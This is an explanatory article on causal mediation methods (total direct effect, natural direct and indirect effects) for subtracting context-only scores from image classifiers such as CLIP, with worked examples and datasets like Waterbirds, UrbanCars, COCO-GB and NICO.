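# Causal mediation methods for reducing context-driven errors in image classifiers

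## How context misleads an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Many classifiers use the surroundings as well as the object, so water in a picture raises the score for "waterbird" regardless of which bird is shown. Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it acts. Correction methods based on it estimate the score that the surroundings alone would produce and subtract some or all of it from the classifier's output.

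The standard example of misleading context is a landbird in front of a lake, which a classifier may label a waterbird. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space and classifies an image by its similarity to class descriptions. The smallest of their four CLIP models labelled 88% of landbirds correctly over land but only 35% over water, mistaking the rest for waterbirds. When they showed CLIP scenery with no object in it, it still gave high scores to classes absent from the picture, so an empty stretch of ocean may score well for "albatross".

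Context here means everything in an image except the object being classified, including the background, scene and accompanying objects. Researchers often discuss errors caused by context under the terms "shortcut learning" or "spurious correlation". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the waterbird as its running example and lists related problems, including classifiers that relied on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures.

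### From picture to class score

A classifier's last step computes a number for each class, called the class score or logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Software may then convert the scores to probabilities, but the methods discussed here mostly use the scores themselves. The context-only score is the class score that the model gives, or would give, with the object's evidence removed and the context kept.

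Older classifiers learn a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. CLIP needs no such list in training. It has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a vector of the same length. To classify a bird, a user writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a landbird", "a photo of a waterbird"), encodes the descriptions, encodes the picture, and compares:

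S(image, c) = ⟨v, t_c⟩ / τ

Here v is the image vector, t_c the text vector for class c, and τ a constant that sets the scale. Both vectors have length one, so the inner product ⟨v, t_c⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not been trained on the particular task. The text names only the object, but v has to summarise the whole picture, so the context around the object can affect the classification.

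The image encoder in these experiments is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, the ViT-B/32 version uses 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch becomes a token, which is a list of numbers. The network also adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

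The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the ViT-B models. In each layer, a set of attention heads first moves information between tokens. For the class token, each head computes a weight for every token, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted contents to the class token. A small feed-forward network then updates each token separately. After the last layer, a linear map converts the class token into the final image vector v, which lies in the space that images and texts share. No step in this procedure marks patches as bird or water, and information from both is added to the same class token.

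### Why training teaches the shortcut

CLIP learns from pictures with captions collected from the web. The versions that Peng and colleagues tested had seen LAION-2B, a collection of more than 2.3 billion such pairs. Training takes a batch of pairs, raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between pictures and other captions. How often an object and a scene turn up together in the data therefore matters a great deal, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures it:

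PMI(x, z) = log [ p(x, z) / (p(x) · p(z)) ]

The numerator is the share of pictures with both object x and scene z. The denominator is the share expected if x and z were independent.

Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 100 show an albatross, 200 show the sea and 300 show a forest. By chance, about 20 photographs would show an albatross with the sea and 30 would show one with a forest. If 90 show an albatross with the sea, the ratio of the observed to the expected frequency is 0.09 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 4.5, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.5. If two show an albatross with a forest, the ratio is 0.002 / (0.1 × 0.3), or about 0.07, and the PMI is about −2.7.

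A training step on a photograph of an albatross over waves pulls the picture's vector, including the part that comes from the waves, towards the caption's vector. Only pictures of seas with other captions, or of albatrosses elsewhere, can undo the pull on the waves, and such pictures are scarce where PMI is high. Peng and colleagues derive this from the gradient of CLIP's training loss and find two consequences. The vector for the sea drifts towards the text vector for "albatross", which raises the context-only score. The interaction, which is the part of the score that appears only when object and context occur together, also grows.

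The derivation is a sketch, since it follows only the most competitive wrong captions in a batch. Peng and colleagues support it empirically with a correlation between CLIP's accuracy gap on pictures of women and of men with a given object and the PMI between gender and that object. A different shortcut provides cleaner evidence. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar transparent watermark to all the test pictures and changed nothing else, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common pre-transformer network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Zero-shot CLIP lost much less accuracy overall, but its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 12 to 16 percentage points, as expected if the watermark itself counts as evidence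 for the class. They then found watermarked cartons in LAION as well.

A small calculation with invented scores shows how the shortcut can change a classifier's decision. It sets the interaction to zero, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues assume for combinations of object and context that are rare in the training data.

| Landbird over water | Score for "landbird" | Score for "waterbird" |
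|---|---|---|
| From the bird (object evidence) | 5 | 3 |
| From the water (context-only score) | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a classifier is given a photo of a woodland bird against water. The bird adds two points to the right class's lead, but the water adds three to the wrong class's, so the wrong class wins by one point. This kind of error occurs whenever the context's lead for the wrong class exceeds the object's lead for the right one. A clearer view of the bird could therefore correct the error just as well as a weaker influence from the water. In a familiar pairing, such as the same bird in a wood, the object and context both raise the score of the right class, so the context's influence goes unnoticed.

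### Where context helps

Context is often useful because it usually favors the correct class. A distant car may cover only a few grey pixels, and a blurred or half-hidden animal may not show enough of itself to be identified. The surrounding road or pasture is then legitimate evidence, and a person would use it too.

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training*, looked for both helpful and harmful effects of context in MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object categories. They compared one network trained on all the categories with separate networks trained on one category each. The shared network could learn which objects tend to appear together, while a network that learned only "car" or "no car" had less opportunity to do so. In pictures with a parking meter, for example, they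 measured how often each approach found a car that was there. For the pairs they examined, the shared network found more of the objects that were present but also reported more objects that were absent.

Xie and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence both helps and harms. The comparison is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't quite prove it, since a network that simply answers "present" more readily would also raise both rates. Even so, a method that removes all context will lose correct answers along with wrong ones. A more promising approach is to remove the score that context produces when the object is absent, but keep the help it gives in recognising an object that is present.

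### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph helps separate the harmful part of context's influence from the useful part. It is a diagram with one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph that Peng and colleagues draw, the image supplies an object and a context. One arrow runs from the object to the prediction, which is the desired route. A second runs from the context straight to the prediction and produces the score for the absent albatross. A third route runs from both object and context to the prediction through features that depend on both. A variable that sits between cause and effect in this way is called a mediator. A dashed line between object and context shows that they tend to occur together, without implying that either causes the other.

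The graph is an assumption, and researchers disagree about it. Xie and colleagues draw no direct arrow from the accompanying objects to the prediction. In their graph, these objects affect the prediction only through the shared features, which therefore carry both the helpful and the harmful effects. Researchers can't tell from the images alone which graph is right, and the choice affects what a method subtracts.

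An intervention sets a variable by hand, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the imaginary collection above, nine in ten albatross photographs show the sea, so a high average score for "albatross" could come from the bird or from the water. Cutting out the albatrosses and pasting them onto randomly chosen backgrounds breaks this link, so if the average score stays high, the bird is responsible. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for interventions, and p(Y | do(x)) is the probability of prediction Y when someone puts object x in the image rather than finding it there.

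A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, if a classifier labelled a landbird in front of a lake as a waterbird, we can ask whether the "waterbird" score would have been as high with the bird gone and the lake unchanged. In medicine, such questions have no direct answer because the same patient cannot both take and not take a drug. A classifier can be run twice, but a photograph of the same lake at the same moment without the bird rarely exists. The methods differ mainly in how they make up for this missing photograph.

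### Four test sets with controlled context

An ordinary test set hides the problem because it has the same common pairings of objects and surroundings as the training data. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) found that captioning models got the person's gender wrong in 7.7% of cases on the usual test pictures and in 12.1% on a set with balanced surroundings. Studies in this area repeatedly use four datasets that deliberately vary the context.

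**Waterbirds** is a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in a bird-species collection, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In causal terms, this is an intervention on the background. Waterbirds and landbirds on the two kinds of background make four groups. In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test data, each kind is split evenly between land and water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test pictures. A context error occurs when the classifier labels a landbird on water as a waterbird, or a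 waterbird on land as a landbird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

The 95% figure does not apply to zero-shot CLIP, which never trains on these pictures. Any link CLIP makes between water and waterbirds comes from its web training data. A classifier trained on Waterbirds and a zero-shot model can therefore fail on the same group because of correlations of different strength, so their results are not directly comparable.

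**UrbanCars** adds a second misleading cue. Li and colleagues built each picture from a car, a background and another object to the car's right. The classifier must tell urban cars (e.g., sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (e.g., trucks and vans). The background can be urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road), and so can the object (a fire hydrant or a cow), which gives eight groups. In training, each cue matches the car's type in 95% of pictures, independently of the other. Both cues match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test pictures have no such correlation. A typical context error is labelling a sedan on a field road as a country car.

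The design lets researchers test whether reducing a classifier's reliance on one cue increases its reliance on another, which Li and colleagues found to be common. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), lists 8,000 training pictures, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Peng and colleagues give a figure of 1,000, which equals the validation and test sets combined. They report results for only three kinds of pairing and omit the hardest, in which the background and the accompanying object both point to the wrong class.

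**COCO-GB** uses unedited photographs. Tang and colleagues took MS-COCO pictures of a single person and inferred the person's gender from each picture's five human-written captions. For each object category, they then calculated the share of its pictures that showed men rather than women. The average share was 0.65 in the training pictures, and 90% of the surfboard pictures showed only men. Version 1 is a test set of 500 pictures per gender, selected so that most objects appear about equally often with women and men, which lowers the average share to 0.52. Version 2 fills the test set with pairings that are unusual in training, such as a woman with a skateboard. A model makes a context error when it labels a man a woman because he is in a kitchen, or labels a female surfer a man because of her board.

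The labels are somewhat noisy. Human checkers agreed with 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels, so a difference of a point or two between the genders on this set deserves little weight.

**NICO** controls context the most loosely of the four. In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) combined 19 animal and vehicle classes with 188 contexts, searched Google and Bing images for each combination ("dog on grass"), and screened the results by hand, keeping nearly 25,000 pictures. Every class has nine or ten contexts, and each pairing of class and context forms a group. A researcher can train on some contexts and test on the others, as *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) does with seven contexts per animal. A researcher can also run a zero-shot model and find the context in which it performs worst on each class. For example, the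 model might recognise a dog on grass but mistake a dog on snow for another animal.

NICO's "contexts" include attributes and actions of the object itself, such as "black", "brown" and "white" for bears and "lying" and "running" for dogs. A classifier that fails on white bears may therefore have trouble with the fur rather than the background. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that few of the contexts are distinct environments and divided the animal pictures by colour instead. NICO results are thus weaker evidence about the effect of background than Waterbirds results, though NICO's photographs are more natural.

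### Evidence from recent models

Even large CLIP models still have this problem. The largest model that Peng and colleagues tested, ViT-H/14, recognised 69% of waterbirds over water but only 41% over land. Backgrounds also seem to mislead models more than some other shortcuts do. *MiMu* (2025) tested transformers that had learned to rely on either backgrounds or watermarks, randomising the cue at test time. Those that relied on backgrounds did worse.

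Models that write free text make a similar mistake. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked objects in MS-COCO photographs until a detector could no longer find them. They then asked vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, to describe each edited photograph ten times. They kept a photograph if at least five of a model's ten descriptions mentioned the missing object. Their benchmark contains about 800 photographs that had this effect on every model they tried. The models mentioned sinks in kitchens, stop signs at crossroads and trains on railways after these objects had been masked.

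Yang and colleagues chose the pictures because they provoke errors, so the benchmark does not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The models tested, from the Qwen-VL family and LLaVA-1.5, are also older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may do better. Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to the language model, which has learned from text that "sink" tends to follow "kitchen". CLIP's zero-shot classification does not generate text, so correcting its image vector might not fix the same kind of error in a model that does.

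## Choosing which causal effect to keep and which to remove

A correction method that separates the harmful part of context's influence from the useful part has to decide whether to attribute the interaction between object and context to the object or to the context. For example, a classifier may give a grey smudge on a road a high score for "car", but give low scores to the same smudge on a plain background and to the empty road. The method could count the extra score as recognition of the car or as an effect of the road. Causal mediation analysis has a name for each way of dividing the score, but researchers on image classifiers have not used the names consistently.

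### Four scores and the effects between them

Suppose a classifier gives one class the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| | Context absent | Context present |
|---|---|---|
| Object absent | 0 | 1.5 |
| Object present | 2.0 | 4.0 |

On its own, the object adds 2 points and the context adds 1.5. Together they add 4, so the interaction is 0.5. A network cannot process an empty input, so "absent" means that the researcher has replaced the object or context with a reference state, such as a zero vector or a dataset mean.

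Let Y(x, m) be the score, where x is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent, and m is defined the same way for the context. Mediation analysis treats the object as the cause and the context as a mediator, so the object affects the context. Let M(x) be the value of the context when the object has value x. Assume for now that the context appears if and only if the object does, so that M(1) = 1 and M(0) = 0. This assumption is odd for photographs but natural in medicine, where the definitions originated. For example, a drug may give patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it may change the course of their disease.

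| Effect | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 2 at m = 0; 2.5 at m = 1 |
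| Mediated interaction | TE − NDE − NIE | 4 − 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

A direct effect is the change in the classifier's output when the object goes from absent to present while the context stays fixed. The natural direct effect (NDE) fixes the context at the value it has without the object, and the total direct effect (TDE) fixes it at the value it has with the object. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher picks the value. An indirect effect is the change in output when the context changes while the object stays fixed. The object is absent for the natural indirect effect (NIE) and present for the total indirect effect (TIE).

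The total effect of 4 is the sum of the NDE and the TIE (2 + 2), and also of the TDE and the NIE (2.5 + 1.5). The NDE and the NIE add up to only 3.5 because both leave out the interaction. A method that scores classes by the TDE rather than the NDE therefore keeps the interaction.

Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the NDE and the TIE to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called the NDE the "pure direct effect". Robins and Greenland wanted to answer questions such as how much giving up smoking reduces the risk of a heart attack other than by lowering blood pressure. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, kept the definition but replaced "pure" with "natural". VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that the usual indirect effect, here the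 TIE of 2, is the sum of a pure indirect effect (1.5) and a mediated interaction (0.5).

VanderWeele later divided the total effect into four parts, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. The parts are the pure indirect effect, the mediated interaction, the controlled direct effect with the mediator at its reference value, and the reference interaction. The controlled direct effect is 2 here. The reference interaction arises when the mediator is present even without the cause. It is zero here because the context never appears without the object, but it becomes important if the context can appear alone.

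Pearl also proved a relation that makes the TDE easier to interpret. The NDE measures how much the score changes when the object is added to an empty picture. The TDE measures how far the score falls, here from 4 to 1.5, when the object is removed from the actual picture and the context is left in place. In a purely additive model, adding and removing the object change the score by the same amount, so the NDE and TDE are equal.

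### When the interaction matters

In some cases the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then combines with it to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect alone, so the NDE and the NIE are both zero even though the treatment works, and the TDE equals the total effect.

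The smudge on the road is a similar case. If a classifier can recognise a distant car only with the road around it, the car's NDE is zero, while its TDE is the score with both car and road minus the score for the empty road. This is the main reason for preferring the TDE in image classification. Keeping the interaction can also be a drawback. Peng and colleagues showed that CLIP's training strengthens the interaction for familiar pairings, so a method that keeps it also favours albatrosses at sea over albatrosses elsewhere.

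The size and even the sign of the interaction depend on the scale. The sigmoid function, which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1, turns the scores 0, 1.5, 2 and 4 into about 0.50, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.98. On this scale the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.82 + 0.50 = −0.22, and the TDE (0.16) is smaller than the NDE (0.38). The classifier is the same, but once the context has raised the probability to 0.82, it has little room left to rise. Peng and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both define the TDE as a difference between probabilities but compute it from scores, so they keep the interaction on the score scale.

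### The total direct effect in scene graphs

Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), a different team from COCO-GB's, brought the TDE into computer vision in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*. A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "dog, standing on, surfboard". They used a version of Visual Genome, the standard dataset, with 150 object categories and 50 relations. Its annotators chose vague relations such as "on" and "near" far more often than precise ones, so a model trained on their labels tends to report only that the dog is "on" the surfboard. But some of what the model learns from these labels is useful, because it rules out relations such as an apple wearing a hat.

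The causal graph has four variables. I is the image, X the visual features of a pair of objects, Z the class labels of the two objects, and Y the scores for the possible relations. The network extracts X from I and predicts Z from X. It then computes Y from X, Z, and the part of I around the pair. Here, the features of the dog and the surfboard are the object evidence, and their labels and the scene are the context.

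The corrected score is

TDE = Y_x(u) − Y_x̄,z(u)

where u is the picture, x the actual features, x̄ the reference state (the average features over the training set) and z the labels found from the actual features. The network scores the relations twice. The first run is the ordinary one. In the second, average features replace those of the dog and the surfboard, while the labels "dog" and "surfboard" and the scene stay as they were. The second run gives the model's guess from the labels and the scene, and the method subtracts it.

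The total effect, Y_x(u) − Y_x̄(u), lets the labels change along with the features, so its second run no longer has the information that the pair is a dog and a surfboard. Tang and colleagues argue that the total effect therefore removes only the preferences that hold across the whole dataset, while the TDE removes those specific to the pair. They tested both, along with the NIE, on an existing model called MOTIFS:

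| Score used to choose the relation | True labels given | Labels inferred | Unseen combinations, labels inferred | Finding a picture from its captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 39.9 |
| TE | 29.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 49.9 |
| NIE | 1.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 29.2 |
| TDE | 29.1 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 53.6 |

The first two columns show mean recall, which is the percentage of each relation's annotated cases that appear among the model's top 100 guesses for a picture, averaged over relations so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The third column shows ordinary recall for combinations of two objects and a relation that were absent from training. The last column shows the percentage of pictures that a program ranked in the top 100 out of 1,000 when it searched for each one by matching its captions to scene graphs.

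The TDE does best in every column. Its lead over the total effect is negligible when the model receives the true labels but grows when the model has to infer them, and on unseen combinations the total effect does worse than the original model. The NIE should do badly because it measures only what the labels contribute. Tang and colleagues describe it as worse than the original model, which is true in three of the four columns, but it does slightly better in the other, where the labels are inferred.

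A common alternative is to give rare relations more weight in training. When the true labels were given, this raised mean recall from 15.8 to 21.9, but recall on unseen combinations fell from 14.5 to 0.9, whereas the TDE raised it to 18.2. The TDE did lower ordinary recall, which is dominated by common relations. Tang and colleagues examined these losses and found that the TDE had often replaced a vague relation with a more precise one, such as "on" with "standing on". The scoring counts this as an error if the annotator wrote "on".

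These results are good evidence for subtracting a second run, but they do not show that keeping the interaction helps. The version of MOTIFS in the table adds separate terms for the features, the labels and the scene. The label and scene terms are the same in both runs, so they cancel, which leaves the feature term minus its value for average features. An additive model has no interaction on the score scale, so the NDE would have given exactly the same result.

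The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gain. With true labels given, the feature term alone reached a mean recall of 17.6, against 29.1 for the TDE. If the average features always produce the same output, the method only subtracts a fixed amount for each relation from the feature term. Most of the improvement would then come from cancelling a general preference for common relations, and little of it would be specific to dogs and surfboards. This would also explain why the total effect does almost as well.

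Tang and colleagues also tried a version that allows interaction by multiplying the feature term by a function of all three terms. Mean recall with true labels rose from 16.8 to 28.3. For this version, they compared the TDE only with the original model, so we don't know how much the interaction contributed.

### One subtraction under two names

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. Many models learn to answer from the question alone. In an older dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to about 40% of questions about sport, and "yes" to nearly 90% of those that begin "Do you see a". A model may also answer "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas that are green in the picture. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) treated this as a problem of mediation.

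Their graph contains the question Q, the image V, the combined knowledge K that the model draws from both, and the answer A. Arrows run from Q and V to K, and from Q, V and K to A. The shortcut is the arrow from Q straight to A, so here the misleading input is the cause and the shortcut is its natural direct effect:

NDE = Y(q, v\*, k\*) − Y(q\*, v\*, k\*)

A star marks an input that the model does not receive, or the value that K takes without its inputs. Niu and colleagues subtract this from the total effect and call the remainder the total indirect effect:

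TIE = Y(q, v, k) − Y(q, v\*, k\*)

This is the same subtraction as before, as the table of four scores shows. With the question as the context and the image as the object, the full score is 4 and the score from the question alone is 1.5, which leaves 2.5. Tang and colleagues treat the wanted evidence as the cause and call such a difference a TDE. Niu and colleagues, an overlapping team, treat the shortcut as the cause and call it a TIE. Peng and colleagues describe *Counterfactual VQA* as a use of the TDE, which adds to the confusion. The choice of name does not change the subtraction, but if the object is the cause, the TIE in the example is 2 and measures a different effect.

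"Indirect" is also a loose description of what Niu and colleagues keep. They subtract the direct effect of the question alone from the total effect of the question and image together, so the remainder includes the direct arrow from the image to the answer as well as the route through K. The question can still help through K, for instance by indicating that the answer should be a colour. They give this as their reason for not simply discarding the question-only part of the model.

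Xie and colleagues work on multi-label classification, in which a picture may contain several of the listed objects. Their TDE is the prediction for the full picture minus the prediction with the target object masked. The method doesn't know where the target is, however, and a subtraction can give negative values. They therefore replace it with an addition:

score for the full picture + λ × score for the target without the accompanying objects

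Here λ is an adjustable weight, and a value of 1 worked well in their experiments. They present the two forms as equivalent, but the example gives different results:

| | Full picture | After subtraction | After addition (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and context present | 4 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Context only | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

Subtraction removes the score that comes from context alone, so an absent object scores zero. Addition leaves the absent object's score at 1.5 and widens the gap between the scores for present and absent objects from 2.5 to 4.5. The wider gap could improve a classifier because the object counts for more relative to its context, but a strong enough context could still cause a false detection.

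CounterfactualCLIP, the method of Peng and colleagues, returns to subtraction. Peng and colleagues want to block the direct arrow from scene to prediction and keep the route through the interaction features. They subtract an estimate of the score for the scene with the object at its reference state. The four approaches compare as follows:

| Task | Source of the shortcut | Variable between cause and prediction | Name for what remains |
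|---|---|---|---|
| Scene graphs | Object labels and scene | Object labels | TDE |
| Visual question answering | Question | Combined knowledge | TIE |
| Multi-label classification | Accompanying objects | Shared features | TDE |
| Zero-shot classification (CounterfactualCLIP) | Scene | Interaction features | TDE |

### Whether context is a mediator

The name "total direct effect" applies only when there is a mediator, which has to respond to the cause. The labels in the scene-graph network are mediators because the network computes them from the object features. The combined knowledge in visual question answering is also a mediator. The scene in a photograph isn't, because it doesn't respond to the object. Removing an albatross, for example, leaves the sea where it was. Peng and colleagues' causal graph also has no arrow from object to scene.

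If the scene in the example is present regardless of the object, then M(1) and M(0) both equal 1. The TE, NDE and TDE all become 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is the controlled direct effect at the observed scene, and the NIE and TIE become zero. The interaction of 0.5 remains, but it is now a reference interaction because the scene no longer depends on the object.

The contrast between the TDE and the NDE therefore disappears for photographs, but we still have to choose the scene in which to measure the object's effect. The object adds 2.5 points in the observed scene, including the interaction, and 2 points in a blank scene, where the interaction drops out. At full strength, CounterfactualCLIP's subtraction is meant to estimate the effect in the observed scene.

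The correction concerns the score that a trained network gives a single finished picture, and removing the bird from that picture does not change the background. An arrow from object to scene is still reasonable in a graph of how image datasets are made, because objects do influence scenes at that stage. Sagawa and colleagues chose the background for each bird in the Waterbirds training set partly according to its type, and photographers go to sea to photograph albatrosses.

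The features that depend on both object and context are mediators, since they respond to the object. But treating them as the mediator in the TDE would remove the interaction that the TDE is meant to keep. Suppose these features supply the 0.5 points of interaction. A strict TDE would remove the object but hold the features at the value they had with the object present. The score would then fall from 4 to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the TDE would be 4 − 2 = 2.

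Peng and colleagues instead estimate the score without the object or the interaction, and subtract it from the full score to get 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Xie and colleagues use the same symbol for the shared features in both terms of their formula, but they describe the second term as what the accompanying object produces when the target is masked. In both graphs, this quantity is the total effect of the object with the rest of the picture held fixed. They need this effect, although the name suggests a different one.

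Context does act as a mediator in one sense. By the later layers of a vision transformer, attention has mixed some information about the bird into the water tokens. CounterfactualCLIP takes its background tokens from an ordinary run with the bird in the picture, so it uses the background as altered by the bird, which matches the definition of the TDE. But those tokens may carry object evidence, and the subtraction would remove some of that too. Masking the bird's pixels and running the network again would prevent this, but the network would then see an image with a region missing.

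### What rerunning a network solves

Measuring the natural direct effect (NDE) of a drug requires knowing how each patient would respond to the drug if they took the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. Pearl notes that this would mean testing the same people with and without treatment, which is rarely possible.

Researchers need an extra assumption, called cross-world independence, to estimate the average effect from separate groups. Under this assumption, among similar patients, how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug is unrelated to how the patient would respond to the drug at a given dose of aspirin. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that no randomised experiment could test this, even in principle, because no one can observe both quantities in the same patient.

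This difficulty does not arise with a network. A researcher can run it on a picture, store the labels it infers, blank the object features, put the stored labels back and run the rest again. The second score combines labels from one situation with features from another, and is as easy to compute as the first. The researcher does not need to assume cross-world independence, because the score is computed rather than inferred from other cases. Hidden common causes of mediator and outcome do not bias the result either, since the researcher sets the values directly and everything else in the network stays the same. This method gives an effect for each picture, whereas a medical study usually gives only an average.

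The network also helps answer an older objection to natural effects, that a causal claim should correspond to some possible manipulation. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a partial answer by Robins and Richardson, which splits the treatment into one part that affects only the mediator and another that affects the outcome without going through the mediator. In medicine, researchers have to show that such a split makes sense, but in a network with separate branches, an engineer can carry it out by sending the actual features to the branch that infers labels and average features to the branch that scores relations.

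*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments (2012)* warns that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention. For a network, the steps are clear, but how they relate to "the object" and "the context" may not be. A bird's reflection in a lake, for example, could belong to either. In the scene-graph network, the scene region is a box around both objects, so it still shows the dog and the surfboard after the method blanks their features. In the multiplying version, where the scene term doesn't simply cancel, the supposed context-only score can therefore include object evidence.

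The edited input may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. An average of all object features describes no actual object, and a picture with a bird-shaped hole still shows the outline of a bird. The network's score for either one partly reflects its response to the strange input. Tang and colleagues chose the average over a zero vector as the reference state because it worked slightly better. If another reference state lowered the context-only score in the example from 1.5 to 1, the object's effect would rise from 2.5 to 3 without any change to the picture or the network.

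## Estimating the context-only score by blanking, extra branches or patches

A method that subtracts the context-only score must first estimate it. Because no picture of the context alone is available, the method runs a network a second time on a substitute. The substitutes differ in what the network receives and how much new training they require.

| Approach | What the second run receives | New training |
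|---|---|---|
| Blanked features | The picture's features, with a reference state in place of the object's | None |
| Edited picture | A copy with the object masked, painted over or regenerated | None for the classifier, though a generator needs its own |
| Context branch | A masked copy, sent to a separate network | Yes |
| Learned context vector | A vector meant to represent the context | Yes |
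| Patches | Crops of the picture, some of which may show the object | Optional |

### Blanking the object's features

Some networks compute a feature vector for each object and combine it with the rest of the picture later. The scene-graph network of Tang and colleagues works this way, so its second run repeats only the later layers. That run takes little computing time, but the method needs a network that keeps the object's features separate, and usually a box around the object.

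The obvious reference state is a vector of zeros, but zero does not necessarily mean "no object". Suppose one feature measures the length of a bird's neck. It averages 4 over the training set, and the bird in the picture has a value of 3. The next layer multiplies the feature by 0.2 for "landbird" and by 1 for "waterbird". The object evidence is the weight times the difference between the feature and its reference value:

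| Reference state | Evidence for "landbird" | Evidence for "waterbird" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 × (3 − 0) = 0.6 | 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 | Waterbird |
| Mean | 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2 | 1 × (3 − 4) = −1 | Landbird |

The corrected score depends on the choice of reference state. In an additive network, changing the reference state from r to r′ shifts the corrected score of class c by w_c · (r − r′), where w_c holds the weights for that class. This shift is the same for every picture but differs between classes. If object and context interact, the shift also varies from picture to picture.

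The mean is usually closer to the values seen in training than zero is, but it describes an average object, so the supposed context-only score still includes some object evidence. The mean also depends on the make-up of the training set. If most of the birds are landbirds, average features favour "landbird", and the subtraction lowers that class's score.

Deciding what to blank can also be hard. When Tang and colleagues gave their network the true labels, changing the features could no longer change the labels, so they replaced the labels too, again with a training-set mean, to compute the total effect.

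### Removing the object from the picture

Editing the picture works with any classifier, because it only requires running the classifier again on the edited picture. The simplest edit covers the object with black, grey or an average colour. A rectangular mask hides the bird's outline, which a closely fitted mask would reveal, but it also covers some of the water.

A mask's unnatural look can also change the classifier's decision. In the earlier example of a landbird over water, the full scores were 6 for "landbird" and 7 for "waterbird", and the context-only scores were 1 and 4. Subtracting the context-only scores leaves 5 and 3, so the classifier correctly chooses "landbird". But if a black rectangle in a lake looks odd enough to lower the context-only "waterbird" score from 4 to 1.5 without changing the "landbird" one, the corrected scores become 5 and 5.5, and the classifier is wrong again.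 Shifting both context-only scores by the same amount would not change the decision.

Inpainting programs fill the hole with plausible surroundings, which makes the picture look more natural. But they also learn from photographs, so they may fill a hole in a lake with another waterbird. Researchers therefore have to check that the object is gone. HII-DPO used a detector for this check when building its benchmark.

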